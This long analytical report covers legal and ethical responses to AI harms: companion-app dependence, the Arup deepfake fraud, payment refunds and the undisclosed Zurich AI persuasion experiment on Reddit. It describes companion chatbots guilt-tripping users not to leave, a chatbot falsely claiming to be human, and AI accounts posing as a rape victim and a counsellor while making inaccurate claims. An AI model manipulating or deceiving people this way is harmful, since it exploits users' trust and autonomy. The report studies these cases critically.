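People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable than those who spent less. This is the trial's best-known result, but it is a correlation. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot but not the time spent with it, and their two preregistered research questions were about voice and topic, according to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). They accounted for how lonely people were at the start, but loneliness that arose during the trial, for example after a break-up in the second week, could have led to longer conversations rather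 than resulted from them.

In the randomised comparisons, people who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than those who used text for the same amount of time each day, though these advantages faded with heavy use. People assigned personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who could choose any topic. Among heavy users, impersonal conversation was associated with greater dependence, which suggests that a general assistant can also become a habit.

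Comparing people with the same daily use may also make an engaging design look less harmful than it is. People used the engaging voice for 6.2 minutes a day and text for 4.4. If longer use causes dependence, part of the harm from an engaging voice would come from the extra minutes, and this comparison leaves out that part.

The trial's findings may also apply only partly to Replika. Most participants had never used a companion app, and the average participant talked for only 5.3 minutes a day. The heaviest user averaged 28 minutes, much less than someone who spends half the night talking to a companion.

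*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reported an earlier experiment in which people talked to a companion every day for a week. They felt less lonely after each session and were significantly less lonely than a control group on four of the seven days. This is better evidence of cause than the correlation with heavy use, but it covers only one week and measures how people felt straight after a conversation. Both results could be true, because a companion that relieves loneliness within minutes is easy to turn to again, and someone who always turns to it may stop looking for company elsewhere.

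### The Italian fine

In April 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined Luka, the maker of the companion app Replika, €5 million. According to the authority's announcement, *AI*, as of 2 February 2023 Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing users' data, its privacy policy was inadequate, and it did not check users' ages although it claimed to exclude minors. The authority found that Luka's newer age checks were also deficient. It ordered the company to comply with the law and opened a separate investigation into how it trained its model. An appeal was pending when the authority announced the fine.

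None of these findings concerns emotional harm to adults. EDPB's *AI*, a summary from the board that coordinates Europe's data protection authorities, lists the articles Luka infringed. They cover the lawfulness and transparency of data processing, how much data a company collects, and its responsibility for compliance. Luka could have met all these requirements and still sold a companion app that begged lonely people not to log off. The age checks are a partial exception, since they would keep some children off the app.

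The authority might also have argued that it is unfair to use what people confide in a companion to keep them talking, since one of the articles it cited also requires companies to process data fairly. But data protection law would be an indirect way to regulate messages such as "I need you", which an app can send without knowing anything about the user.

### A guilt-inducing goodbye under consumer law

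Consumer law applies more directly because it covers how a company influences its customers. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a practice is aggressive if it uses harassment, coercion or undue influence to significantly impair the average consumer's freedom of choice. It must also cause them, or be likely to cause them, to take a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have taken. A transactional decision is one about whether, how or on what terms to buy, pay for, keep or give up a product, or whether to exercise a contractual right.

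Suppose a woman tells her AI companion that she is cancelling her subscription, and it replies that it exists only for her and is afraid of being alone. If she keeps paying, she has clearly made a transactional decision. If she was only going to bed and stayed to talk for another ten minutes, this is less clear. The European Commission's guidance on the directive interprets "transactional decision" broadly enough to include continuing to use a service, so her staying could count. The argument is strongest for apps that show advertisements, because they earn money directly from the extra minutes.

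A regulator could cite the goodbye study, which shows that such messages keep people in conversations they have said they want to end. The regulator would not have to prove significant harm, which the AI Act's ban on manipulation requires. It would still have to show that the pleading was undue influence and significantly impaired the average consumer's freedom. The company would argue that anyone can close an app.

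The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) applies tests for deceptive and unfair practices much like those in Florida's suit against OpenAI. A guilt-inducing goodbye such as "I need you" would probably not count as deceptive because, although the statement is false, most users know they are talking to software and would not take it literally.

Deception is easier to show when a chatbot claims to be human. Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, asked several companion chatbots in November 2026 whether they were human. One on the app Nastia replied that it was "fully flesh and blood", while Pi correctly said it was an AI. Some of the other false answers came from chatbots playing characters such as Oscar Wilde, and a reasonable person would probably not believe those. A company could also deceive people by advertising that its companion improves their wellbeing if its own data showed the opposite.

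Substantial injury would be the hardest condition of the unfairness test to meet. The FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness says that emotional harm will not ordinarily be enough, so the agency would probably have to rely on financial harm, harm to health or the combined effect on many users. The other conditions are easier to meet. A user can hardly avoid a tactic that begins when she tries to leave, and people in the experiments did not enjoy the extra conversation, so there seems to be little benefit to weigh against the harm.

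### The FTC's inquiry

*AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) lists a 67-page complaint to the FTC among recent legal actions over companion apps. Anyone can file such a complaint, and the agency does not have to act on it.

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from users' engagement. Luka was not one of them. The FTC issued the orders under its power to study an industry, so they did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. But they could produce evidence that outside researchers cannot get, such as companies' tests of their goodbye messages.

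### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the 2005 directive. The explanatory memorandum to its *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) says that the directive predates the attention economy and that unfair digital practices endanger people's mental and physical wellbeing as well as their finances.

EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that Article 10 of the act would ban companies from designing or operating online interfaces in a way that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The EU already has a similar rule for online platforms, but the new one would cover every company that deals with consumers online. The Commission could add specific designs to a blacklist and fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for widespread infringements.

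A ban on manipulative interfaces would fit a companion's pleading goodbye fairly well, although a company could argue that the companion's messages are content and not part of the interface. The proposal also defines vulnerability more broadly than the AI Act, covering "any specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair a consumer's judgment, as well as age and disability. The Ghent translator's divorce might make him vulnerable under the proposal, though it did not under the AI Act.

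The proposal would also regulate addictive design. According to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026), users could switch off features such as endless scrolling. An off switch works for a feature that is separate from the rest of the product. Luka could let users stop its companions from pleading, but people depend on Replika in large part because it is affectionate and always available, and few subscribers would want to turn that off.

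The EU KIDS Act, a separate proposal of 17 September, addresses attachment directly, but only for minors. Roeingh (2026) explains in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that providers of companions that minors can use would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Providers of general chatbots would have the same duty. Roeingh asks how a provider could test for harm that may emerge only over time. A four-week trial would be a start, but the MIT and OpenAI trial shows that even a large trial can settle little.

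In *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note that these two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Neither is law yet. The European Parliament and the member states must still agree on the Digital Fairness Act, which would apply 12 months after it entered into force. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome many of the proposal's ideas but question whether its scope is clear enough and whether it can protect consumers effectively.

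Users' distress in February 2023 was documented because it occurred at an identifiable time, but the gradual dependence behind it mostly was not. A guilt-inducing goodbye from a companion app could count as a prohibited aggressive practice under EU consumer law, but it fits the American tests less well, and neither system requires anyone to report that users have become dependent. Italy fined Luka over its data handling and age checks, not over users' dependence.

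## The deepfake video call that cost Arup $25 million

Character Technologies, OpenAI and Luka sold their chatbots openly, so injured users knew which company to blame. In January 2024 fraudsters stole about $25 million from Arup, a British engineering firm, by putting an employee on a video call with deepfakes, AI-generated imitations of real people. When Hong Kong police announced the case the following month, they had arrested nobody and did not say what software the fraudsters had used.

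### From suspicion to fifteen transfers

The employee worked in finance at Arup's Hong Kong office. Dezeen reports that he received a message about a "confidential transaction" from someone who appeared to be the company's chief financial officer in Britain. Magramo reports in *British engineering giant Arup revealed as $25 million deepfake scam victim* that he suspected phishing because the message asked for secrecy. He put his doubts aside after joining a video call with several people who looked and sounded like colleagues he knew.

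Everyone else on the call was fake. According to Hong Kong Free Press (2024), police said the fraudsters had used public footage of the people they imitated, and that the videos were pre-recorded and did not interact with the employee. He made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million to five local bank accounts. The fraud lasted a week, according to Fortune (2024), and he discovered it when he checked with head office in Britain.

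Nothing had malfunctioned. Arup said that its internal systems were not compromised, and the employee used only the access that his job gave him. The software produced convincing faces and voices, as its makers presumably intended. In the World Economic Forum's *This engineering firm was hit by a deepfake fraud*, Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, calls the crime "technology-enhanced social engineering". (Social engineering means tricking people instead of breaking into computers.)

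The video call was plain deception, unlike the bookkeeper's chatbot, which told her nothing false. The employee took a sensible precaution by distrusting a written message and relying instead on what he could see and hear, but the call faked both. A general warning about phishing would probably not have helped him, because he had already suspected it.

### A category without a culprit

This case is easy to classify with incident taxonomies. It fits MIT's subdomain for fraud and scams and Hoffmann's category of misuse. The OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* opens with a similar fraud, in which a woman gave €830,000 to someone posing as Brad Pitt.

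Even so, an annotator would need to know what the software's developer intended. The case was misuse if the fraudsters used a commercial product for dubbing films, but what Hoffmann calls harm by design if they bought software that criminals had written for fraud. The remedies differ, since a film-dubbing company might add safeguards, while the police would want to arrest whoever wrote the criminal software. The public accounts of the Arup case don't establish which kind of software the fraudsters used.

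The label also doesn't help Arup recover its money, which would require someone who could be made to pay. It does help researchers count similar frauds.

### Who could have stopped it?

A company that sells voice cloning could require proof that the person whose voice is being copied has agreed. The EU AI Act's rules on labelling deepfakes would help less here, because a fraudster will not label a fake. Both measures are hard to enforce when nobody knows which tool was used, and a criminal who runs the software on his own computer can avoid a seller's checks.

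A video platform could warn people prominently when a participant joins from outside their organisation. That seems reasonable to ask, but it would not help if the fraudsters had taken over a real account. Requiring the platform to detect the fraud itself would mean having it monitor private calls.

Arup's bank may have noticed little unusual, because large companies often make large payments. The banks that received the money may have had a better chance of spotting the fraud, since five accounts took in an average of HK$40 million each within a week. Whether that was unusual depends on how the accounts had been used before.

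Arup could have required its staff to confirm any unusual payment by calling a number they already had. A check with head office eventually exposed the fraud, so the same check before the first transfer would probably have prevented it. The best argument for leaving such losses with large companies is that they can design their own payment procedures. That argument is less persuasive when the victim is an individual, such as a pensioner who gets a call imitating her daughter's voice.

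### Authorised and unauthorised payments

Payment law generally gives a victim much more protection if the criminal makes the payment than if the victim does. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the British banks' trade association, calls a payment unauthorised if a third party makes it without the account holder's permission. In authorised payment fraud, the criminal tricks the account holder into sending the money.

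Protection for unauthorised payments can be very strong. In a case described in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Payment services* (2026), a Polish woman selling something online followed a link from a supposed buyer and typed her banking details into a fake website. The criminal used them to take about €700. Her bank refused a refund because it said she had been grossly negligent. The court ruled on 15 October 2026 that the bank had to refund her immediately unless it had reasonable grounds to suspect her of fraud and reported them to the authorities. The bank could try to recover the money from her afterwards, but it would have to prove gross negligence.

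If the supposed buyer had instead persuaded her to send the €700 herself, that rule would not have applied. Her claim might then have been weaker even if she had been more careful and more thoroughly deceived.

The reason for the distinction is that a bank chooses the passwords and security checks meant to keep other people out of an account, so it makes sense for the bank to pay when they fail. But when a deceived customer sends money, those checks correctly confirm who she is, and the bank follows a valid instruction, usually without having heard the conversation behind it. In 2023 the UK Supreme Court used similar reasoning in the case of Fiona Philipp, who had sent £700,000 to fraudsters' accounts in the United Arab Emirates. It held that Barclays had no duty to refuse payments she had clearly authorised, but left open whether the bank should have acted faster to get the money back.

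This treats the victim's decision as her own even though someone else manipulated her into it. Britain has since made a large exception.

### Refunds in Britain, America and the EU

Since October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to refund most consumers who fall for authorised push payment (APP) fraud. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the Payment Systems Regulator, sets out the rules. The scheme covers individuals, charities and very small businesses. The victim's bank must normally refund up to £85,000 a claim within five business days, and may deduct up to £100. The bank that received the money then bears half the cost.

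A bank can refuse to reimburse a customer who was not careful enough, for example one who ignored a relevant warning, unless a vulnerability materially affected the customer's ability to resist the scam. The scheme also excludes international payments, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and claims made more than 13 months after the payment, so it would not have helped Philipp. More than 99% of reimbursable claims fall under the £85,000 cap.

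American federal law has no equivalent. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 limits consumers' losses only from transfers that someone else initiates without their authority, so it does not cover payments that consumers are tricked into making themselves. In 2023 banks on the payment network Zelle began refunding some victims of impostors, but under the network's rules rather than federal law.

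The EU is about to take a middle course. Under its new Payment Services Regulation, a payment firm will have to refund the full amount if a fraudster poses as the firm and the customer reports this to the firm and the police, according to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*. Most other deceived payers will still bear their own losses. The technology vendor Binar mentions one other exception, which applies when a firm fails to check properly whether the payee's name matches the account.

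The regulation is not yet law. The Council, which represents the member states, approved it by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026, according to Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026). The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee also approved it on 1 December and that the final vote is due on 14 December. Most of the rules apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force, according to Clifford Chance (2026), so victims are unlikely to benefit before autumn 2028.

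Suppose fraudsters clone the voice of a finance director and make three calls in one afternoon. They tell her father in Leeds and her brother in Ohio that she has had an accident and needs money. They tell a clerk at her 4,000-employee company in London to pay a supplier urgently. All three send the money by domestic bank transfer.

| Victim | Amount sent | Must a bank refund it? | Who bears the loss? |
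|---|---|---|---|
| Her father, a UK consumer | £20,000 | Yes, less up to £100, unless he was not careful enough | The sending and receiving banks, half each |
| Her brother, a US consumer | $25,000 | No, because he made the transfer himself | The brother, unless his bank chooses to refund him |
| Her company, a large UK business | £2 million | No, because the scheme covers only very small businesses | The company, unless it has insurance or a bank recovers the money |

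A father in Lyon fooled by an equally convincing voice would not get a refund under the new EU rules either, because the caller posed as his daughter, not his bank. If the same voice had instead persuaded the brother to give the caller his password, and the caller had made the transfer, the American bank would generally have had to refund him, less $50 if he reported it within two business days.

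The father has an advantage over the families suing chatbot companies because he does not have to find the fraudster, identify the software or prove what he would have done if he had not heard his daughter's voice. The British scheme puts the cost on firms that are easy to find and can help prevent future fraud, even though they deceived nobody.

### What the fraud figures show

There is little evidence in British figures that cases like Arup's are now a large part of fraud. Losses from authorised payment fraud rose 19% in 2025 to £576.4 million, but UK Finance reports that losses fell in the categories closest to the Arup case. Criminals posing as bank staff or police took £55.5 million, down 18%. Those posing as a company's chief executive or another senior official took £5.6 million in 197 cases, down 53%. Victims of this second type got back only 20% of their losses, probably in part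 because most were businesses outside the reimbursement scheme.

These figures cannot show how much AI contributed, because UK Finance sorts the fraud into eight types of scam regardless of whether the criminals used AI. AI may also have helped with investment and romance scams, which both reached record highs. A single British loss as large as Arup's, about £20 million, would have more than quadrupled the total for executive impersonation, so the low total doesn't mean that the risk to any one company is small.

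Total losses to authorised payment fraud have continued to grow, reaching £316 million in the first half of 2026, up 22% on a year earlier, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Victims, including those outside the scheme, got back 65% of the money.

### Did refunds reduce fraud?

Frontier Economics reached the apparently opposite conclusion that the scheme had helped to reduce fraud. It estimated that losses from scams over Faster Payments, Britain's main system for instant transfers, were 21% lower in the scheme's first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year.

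UK Finance counts a case when a bank closes the claim, while Frontier counts it when the victim makes the payment. An investment scam from early 2024 might therefore appear in UK Finance's figures for 2025. Frontier's method is better for judging a policy that began on a specific date, but it misses scams that victims have not yet noticed. UK Finance (2026) objected to the evaluation for this reason, and Frontier accepts that it cannot yet judge the effect on investment scams.

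Frontier also had no comparison group, because the rules applied to every firm at once. Its best evidence is that the firms with the most to lose from the rules improved the most. Before the scheme, a bank whose customers received stolen money generally did not have to refund the victims. After it began, the five firms with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut those rates by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%. Some of that difference could be chance, because unusually high rates tend to fall anyway, but it is consistent with the reasons firms gave Frontier for adding controls.

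Some fraud probably moved elsewhere. Losses on international payments, which the scheme excludes, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Frontier estimates the scheme's net benefit at £17 million to £29 million a year after firms' extra costs. If it adds an assumed £18 million to the benefit for scams not yet reported, and subtracts the whole £39 million rise in international fraud as if the scheme had caused all of it, the range becomes a loss of £4 million to a gain of £8 million. The financial case is fairly weak on the least favourable assumptions, though this calculation leaves out victims' distress and any growth in fraud that the scheme prevented.

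### Do refunds make people careless?

Someone who expects a refund has less reason to check before paying, which is a reasonable worry about any insurance. The British scheme partly addresses it with the £100 deduction and the requirement to take care. The Payment Systems Regulator says there is no evidence of the reckless behaviour some critics predicted.

The evidence for that is decent but not conclusive. Banks rejected only about 4% of claims because the customer had not been careful enough, but they told Frontier that the exception was hard to use, so the true share of careless customers could be higher. The regulator's survey, reported in FF News' *International Fraud Awareness Week*, found that victims who got refunds felt more vigilant afterwards, but this is weak evidence because most people would say so. Only 24% of consumers knew about the scheme in January 2025, which is a better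 reason to doubt the objection, since a refund people have never heard of cannot make them careless. This could change as more people learn about the scheme.

One result does fit the objection. The number of scam payments fell when the scheme began but rose again in spring and summer 2025, mostly in low-value scams such as fake online sales. Buyers might have been taking more chances with small sums. Frontier also found signs that fraudsters were splitting one large payment into several small ones, which would raise the number of payments even if nobody had become less careful.

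The objection is weakest for convincing deepfakes. Arup's employee was suspicious from the start and had no refund scheme to rely on, but he still paid. Making victims bear the loss encourages caution, but it cannot make them recognise a fake that looks and sounds like someone they know.

The banks have a better complaint, which is that refunds repay victims but let criminals keep what they stole. UK Finance wants technology and telecoms companies to share the cost, noting that 66% of authorised fraud cases in 2025 began online and 17% by phone or text. The new EU rules partly do this, as online platforms that leave up fraudulent content after a warning will have to compensate payment firms for the refunds they make. That might work for fake advertisements, but nobody could have reported the Arup video call before it took place.

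The police and Arup have both described the loss in public statements. It fits the category of misuse, or of harm by design if criminals built the tool. The toolmaker is unknown, and no company appears to have had a clear duty to prevent or report this particular fraud. The fraudsters would be held responsible if the police found them, but otherwise Arup bears the loss, whereas a British consumer deceived by the same fake voice could usually get a refund.

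## The undisclosed AI persuasion experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich deceived people on Reddit, a website of user-run discussion forums, to test whether AI could change their opinions. The experiment is not known to have injured anyone or cost anyone money, so any harm lay in the deception itself.

### How the experiment worked

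The forum, r/changemyview, has nearly 4 million users. People post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, and they award a "delta" to any reply that changes their view. The forum's rules forbid undisclosed AI-written comments.

The researchers' anonymous summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three kinds of reply, which they assigned to posts at random. For generic replies, the models received only the post. For personalised ones, another model first inferred the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. For the third kind, the researchers trained a model on comments that had won deltas, so that it would match the forum's style. The system drafted 16 replies to each post, and a model chose the best through a knockout tournament. A researcher then checked it for harmful content, and an account posted it after a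 delay, usually about 15 minutes.

404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the instructions for the guessing step. The instructions falsely stated that the users had given informed consent, so the model did not need to worry about ethics or privacy.

The team tried to launch 34 accounts, but Reddit soon hid the comments of 21 of them from other users, according to Ho (2025), *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum*. The other 13 kept posting. CMV Mod Team's *META* (2025), the moderators' announcement to the forum, lists some of the accounts' invented identities: a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. In all, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and won 137 deltas,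 according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

Personalised AI replies won a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17% and those in the forum's style 9%, compared with 3% for human comments. The researchers concluded that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people, but they had excluded every post that was later deleted, which left 478 of 1,061. Some of the supposedly human comments may also have been written with help from AI. And because a delta only records that someone conceded a point in a forum devoted to changing one's mind, the results don't show whether the change in belief lasted even a month.

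Personalisation, which caused much of the alarm, made no detectable difference. The 95% confidence interval was 13% to 25% for personalised replies and 12% to 23% for generic ones.

### The complaint and the unpublished paper

The university's ethics committee had considered the plan in April 2024 and called the study "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers ran the study without telling anyone on the forum and broke its rule on AI. According to the moderators, the researchers also switched from the values-based arguments the committee had considered to personalised ones without consulting it again. In their summary, the researchers nevertheless stated that the committee had approved the study.

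In March 2025 the researchers told the moderators what they had done. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to apologise and advise against publication. The committee's chair replied that the principal investigator had received a formal warning. But the university considered the risks minimal and the insights important, so it thought suppressing the paper would be disproportionate. On 26 April the moderators told the forum about the experiment.

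Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment wrong "on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. Reddit banned the accounts and later improved its detection tools, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. Within days the researchers agreed not to publish, and they later apologised. No lawsuit appears to have followed. The paper has not been formally published, but Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) links to a saved copy of the summary.

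The university has also denied responsibility. It told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the study began, and that none of its staff or students were working on the project at the time (*How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*). This account is hard to reconcile with the formal warning.

### Who was wronged if nobody was hurt?

The university had some grounds for calling the risks minimal. The posters had invited strangers to argue with them, and the quality of an argument about teachers' pay doesn't depend on who wrote it. Someone who gave up a mistaken belief about pit bulls may even be better off. That person was not harmed if harm means being worse off on balance, which is one definition Carroll and colleagues discuss.

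But the accounts also offered testimony. One described, in the first person, a sexual assault at age 15. Such a story counts as evidence only if it happened to someone, and readers could not have told that it was invented just by thinking harder about it. This fits Susser and colleagues' account of manipulation as hidden influence better than the bookkeeper's case does.

Suppose a woman who really had been assaulted at that age replied with her own story, which she had told to few people. She might have felt better for it and never learned that the other survivor did not exist. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, describes such risks in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). She says participants could have felt humiliated or distressed, and that the trauma therapist persona would probably have kept the study from qualifying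 as low-risk research.

People can also wrong someone without leaving them worse off. The philosopher Arthur Ripstein gives the example of a stranger who lets himself into your home, naps in your bed and leaves no trace. You have lost nothing, but he has used your home without asking. The researchers similarly used people's posting histories and willingness to reconsider an opinion. Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, told Ho that informed consent matters because it underpins respect for persons and supports their autonomy. On this view, the harm occurred as soon as the accounts posted, whether or not anyone changed their mind.

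The forum may also have suffered. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether people would still trust that they were not talking to bots, and whether the forum could work if they didn't. People can reasonably rely on a rule against undisclosed bots even though some bots break it, just as they rely on laws against burglary. So the presence of other bots does not show that this trust was already misplaced and that the experiment only revealed the problem.

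### Why the rules barely applied

Research ethics was the most direct protection, but the Zurich committee could only advise. Switzerland's Human Research Act requires approval for research on diseases and on how the human body works, so it did not cover a study of persuasion. A committee with more power might still have allowed some version of the study. Hurst would consider waiving consent if the risk were low, no other method could answer the question and the knowledge were valuable enough. She would then require researchers to tell participants about the study afterwards and let them withdraw their data. She would also have required the moderators' permission, as a researcher needs a school's permission to study its pupils, but the moderators say they would have refused.

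**Platform terms.** Lee said that Reddit's user agreement prohibited the experiment. But Reddit's main sanction was to ban the accounts, which had little effect because the researchers had finished using them. Reddit could have sued for breach of contract, though it might have struggled to prove how much financial loss the 1,783 comments had caused.

European data protection law treats ethnicity and political opinions as especially sensitive, so guessing them from someone's posts may well have been unlawful. Zurich's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo that she did not know whether the university or individual researchers had conducted the study. The answer would determine which regulator was responsible, because Swiss cantons supervise their own public bodies while a federal commissioner supervises private individuals. Even a successful case would mainly have concerned the personalised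 replies, not the generic ones, which relied on the post alone and persuaded about as many people.

The EU AI Act's duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI took effect 17 months after the experiment ended, and the Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research. Its ban on harmful manipulation already applied in February 2025, but nobody has shown that the comments caused significant harm. California's law on undisclosed bots, in force since 2019, covers only bots that mislead people about being artificial in order to sell them something or influence their vote.

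### If a company or a campaign had done it

Suppose a company had run the same accounts to sell dog-training courses, and an invented dog owner had praised its course in a discussion of pit bulls. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans traders from posing as consumers. In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission rule in effect since October 2024 bans testimonials from consumers who do not exist. Neither requires proof that a reader was harmed.

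A company that only wanted to measure how persuasive its chatbot was would have faced fewer constraints than the Zurich team, as it would probably have had no ethics committee to consult, no journal requirements to meet and no reason to tell the moderators afterwards. The Atlantic's *The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen* (2025) notes that Facebook altered users' news feeds for a week in 2012 to see whether more or less positive content changed what they posted. Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) says companies are probably now running many more unethical experiments with generative AI, though it gives no examples. It calls for laws that make experiments on the public transparent, whoever conducts them.

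The researchers could have used a less intrusive method for some of this work. OpenAI tested how persuasive its models were using a downloaded copy of the same forum's posts, without replying to anyone.

If a political campaign had used the accounts to win votes from Californians, the state's bot law might have applied, though the campaign could have argued that an account is not a bot if a person approves every comment. American federal election law probably would not have required disclosure, because its sponsor disclosure rules cover online messages only if someone pays to place or promote them. The EU has stricter rules, which since October 2025 have required labels on political advertising and banned advertisers from targeting people online by profiling their ethnicity or political opinions.

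### Persuasion with consent

At about the same time, other researchers measured AI persuasion on a far larger scale, with people who had agreed to take part. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in Science in December 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average. In the average condition, the conversations moved people's agreement with a policy by 9.4 points out of 100, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

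On average, personalisation added less than half a point to the shift in opinion. Telling a model to concentrate on information and evidence worked much better, making it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade. But the models that supplied the most information also tended to be less accurate. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by an estimated 15.9 points. In those conditions the AI made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% on average. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

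When the team told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was not significantly more persuasive, so the earlier finding does not mean that lies persuade better than the truth. A more likely explanation is that a model told to produce many facts includes some that are wrong, and listeners cannot check them fast enough.

A study in Nature the same month looked at candidates instead of policies. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes how, before the 2024 election, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The conversations raised support for the chatbot's candidate by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the effect lasted a month. In the United States, Canada and Poland, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than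 those arguing for left-leaning ones, although the researchers had told all of them to stick to facts.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI with people who had good reason to try hard. The human persuaders included elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose their own issues, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

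| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's main advantage was how much it could write. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. In a separate test, it raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as professional fundraisers did.

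These experiments weaken the Zurich team's case for secrecy because they answered most of the team's question using participants who had consented. The team argued that people who know they are in an experiment behave differently than they would towards a hidden bot. This is fair, and experiments with consenting participants could not show whether people would notice an AI account in an ordinary forum. But it justifies at most a small study with harmless arguments and the forum's permission, which would rule out having a bot pose as a rape victim.

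### Shifts in a survey and votes in an election

None of these results shows that a chatbot has changed the outcome of an election. A shift of a few points in support on a 100-point scale is not the same as a shift of a few per cent of the vote. According to Nature's press release, the participants in Lin and colleagues' study knew that the AI would try to persuade them. In a real election, voters hear from both sides and can end a chat whenever they like.

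A chatbot can only persuade people who encounter it, so Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) separate persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. In an invented example, a chatbot shifts the opinions of everyone who talks to it by 10 points, but only 2% of voters talk to it. The average shift across the electorate is 0.2 points, and if 40% of that lasts until election day a month later, 0.08 points remain. An advertisement that shifted people by only half a point but reached 60% of voters would have a larger immediate effect of 0.3 points.

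The Reddit accounts skipped the first step by joining discussions that people were already having. This is the most worrying implication for elections, although the experiment did not measure votes or lasting changes of opinion.

### The Biden robocall

In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a phone call in which an AI clone of President Biden's voice urged them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a magician $150 to make the recording. Like the Zurich researchers, he said he wanted to alert people to the dangers of AI.

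The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million for falsifying the caller ID, which showed the number of a local Democrat who had nothing to do with the calls. The telephone company that carried the calls settled for $1 million. Caller ID law requires an intent to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value, but the commission did not have to prove that any voter had stayed home.

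In June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer of criminal charges of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. His lawyer had argued that the vote was a meaningless straw poll because the national party had not sanctioned it, and that Biden was not a declared candidate in it. Telephone law was easier to apply because it concerned the phone number shown to recipients, which investigators could check.

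The Reddit accounts also impersonated people, but not real individuals. A moderator told Retraction Watch that the accounts had broken Reddit's rule against misleading impersonation. The law is much more likely to protect a real person's voice, name or telephone number. Investigators could ask Biden whether he had recorded the message, but they could not do the same with the survivor, who was invented.

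### The case for leaving persuasion alone

There are good reasons to regulate impersonation more readily than persuasion. Political speech is meant to change people's minds, and a government that could punish arguments for being too effective would be tempted to use that power against its opponents. A limit on persuasiveness would also especially restrict informative speech, because information persuaded people most in the experiments.

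American law protects even some deceptive speech for similar reasons. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about receiving military medals, and the leading opinion rejected the idea that the government may punish a statement merely because it is false. Under that reasoning, a person who pretends to be a survivor to win an argument online has probably not broken the law. As the Character.AI case showed, courts have not settled whether the same protection covers a model's output.

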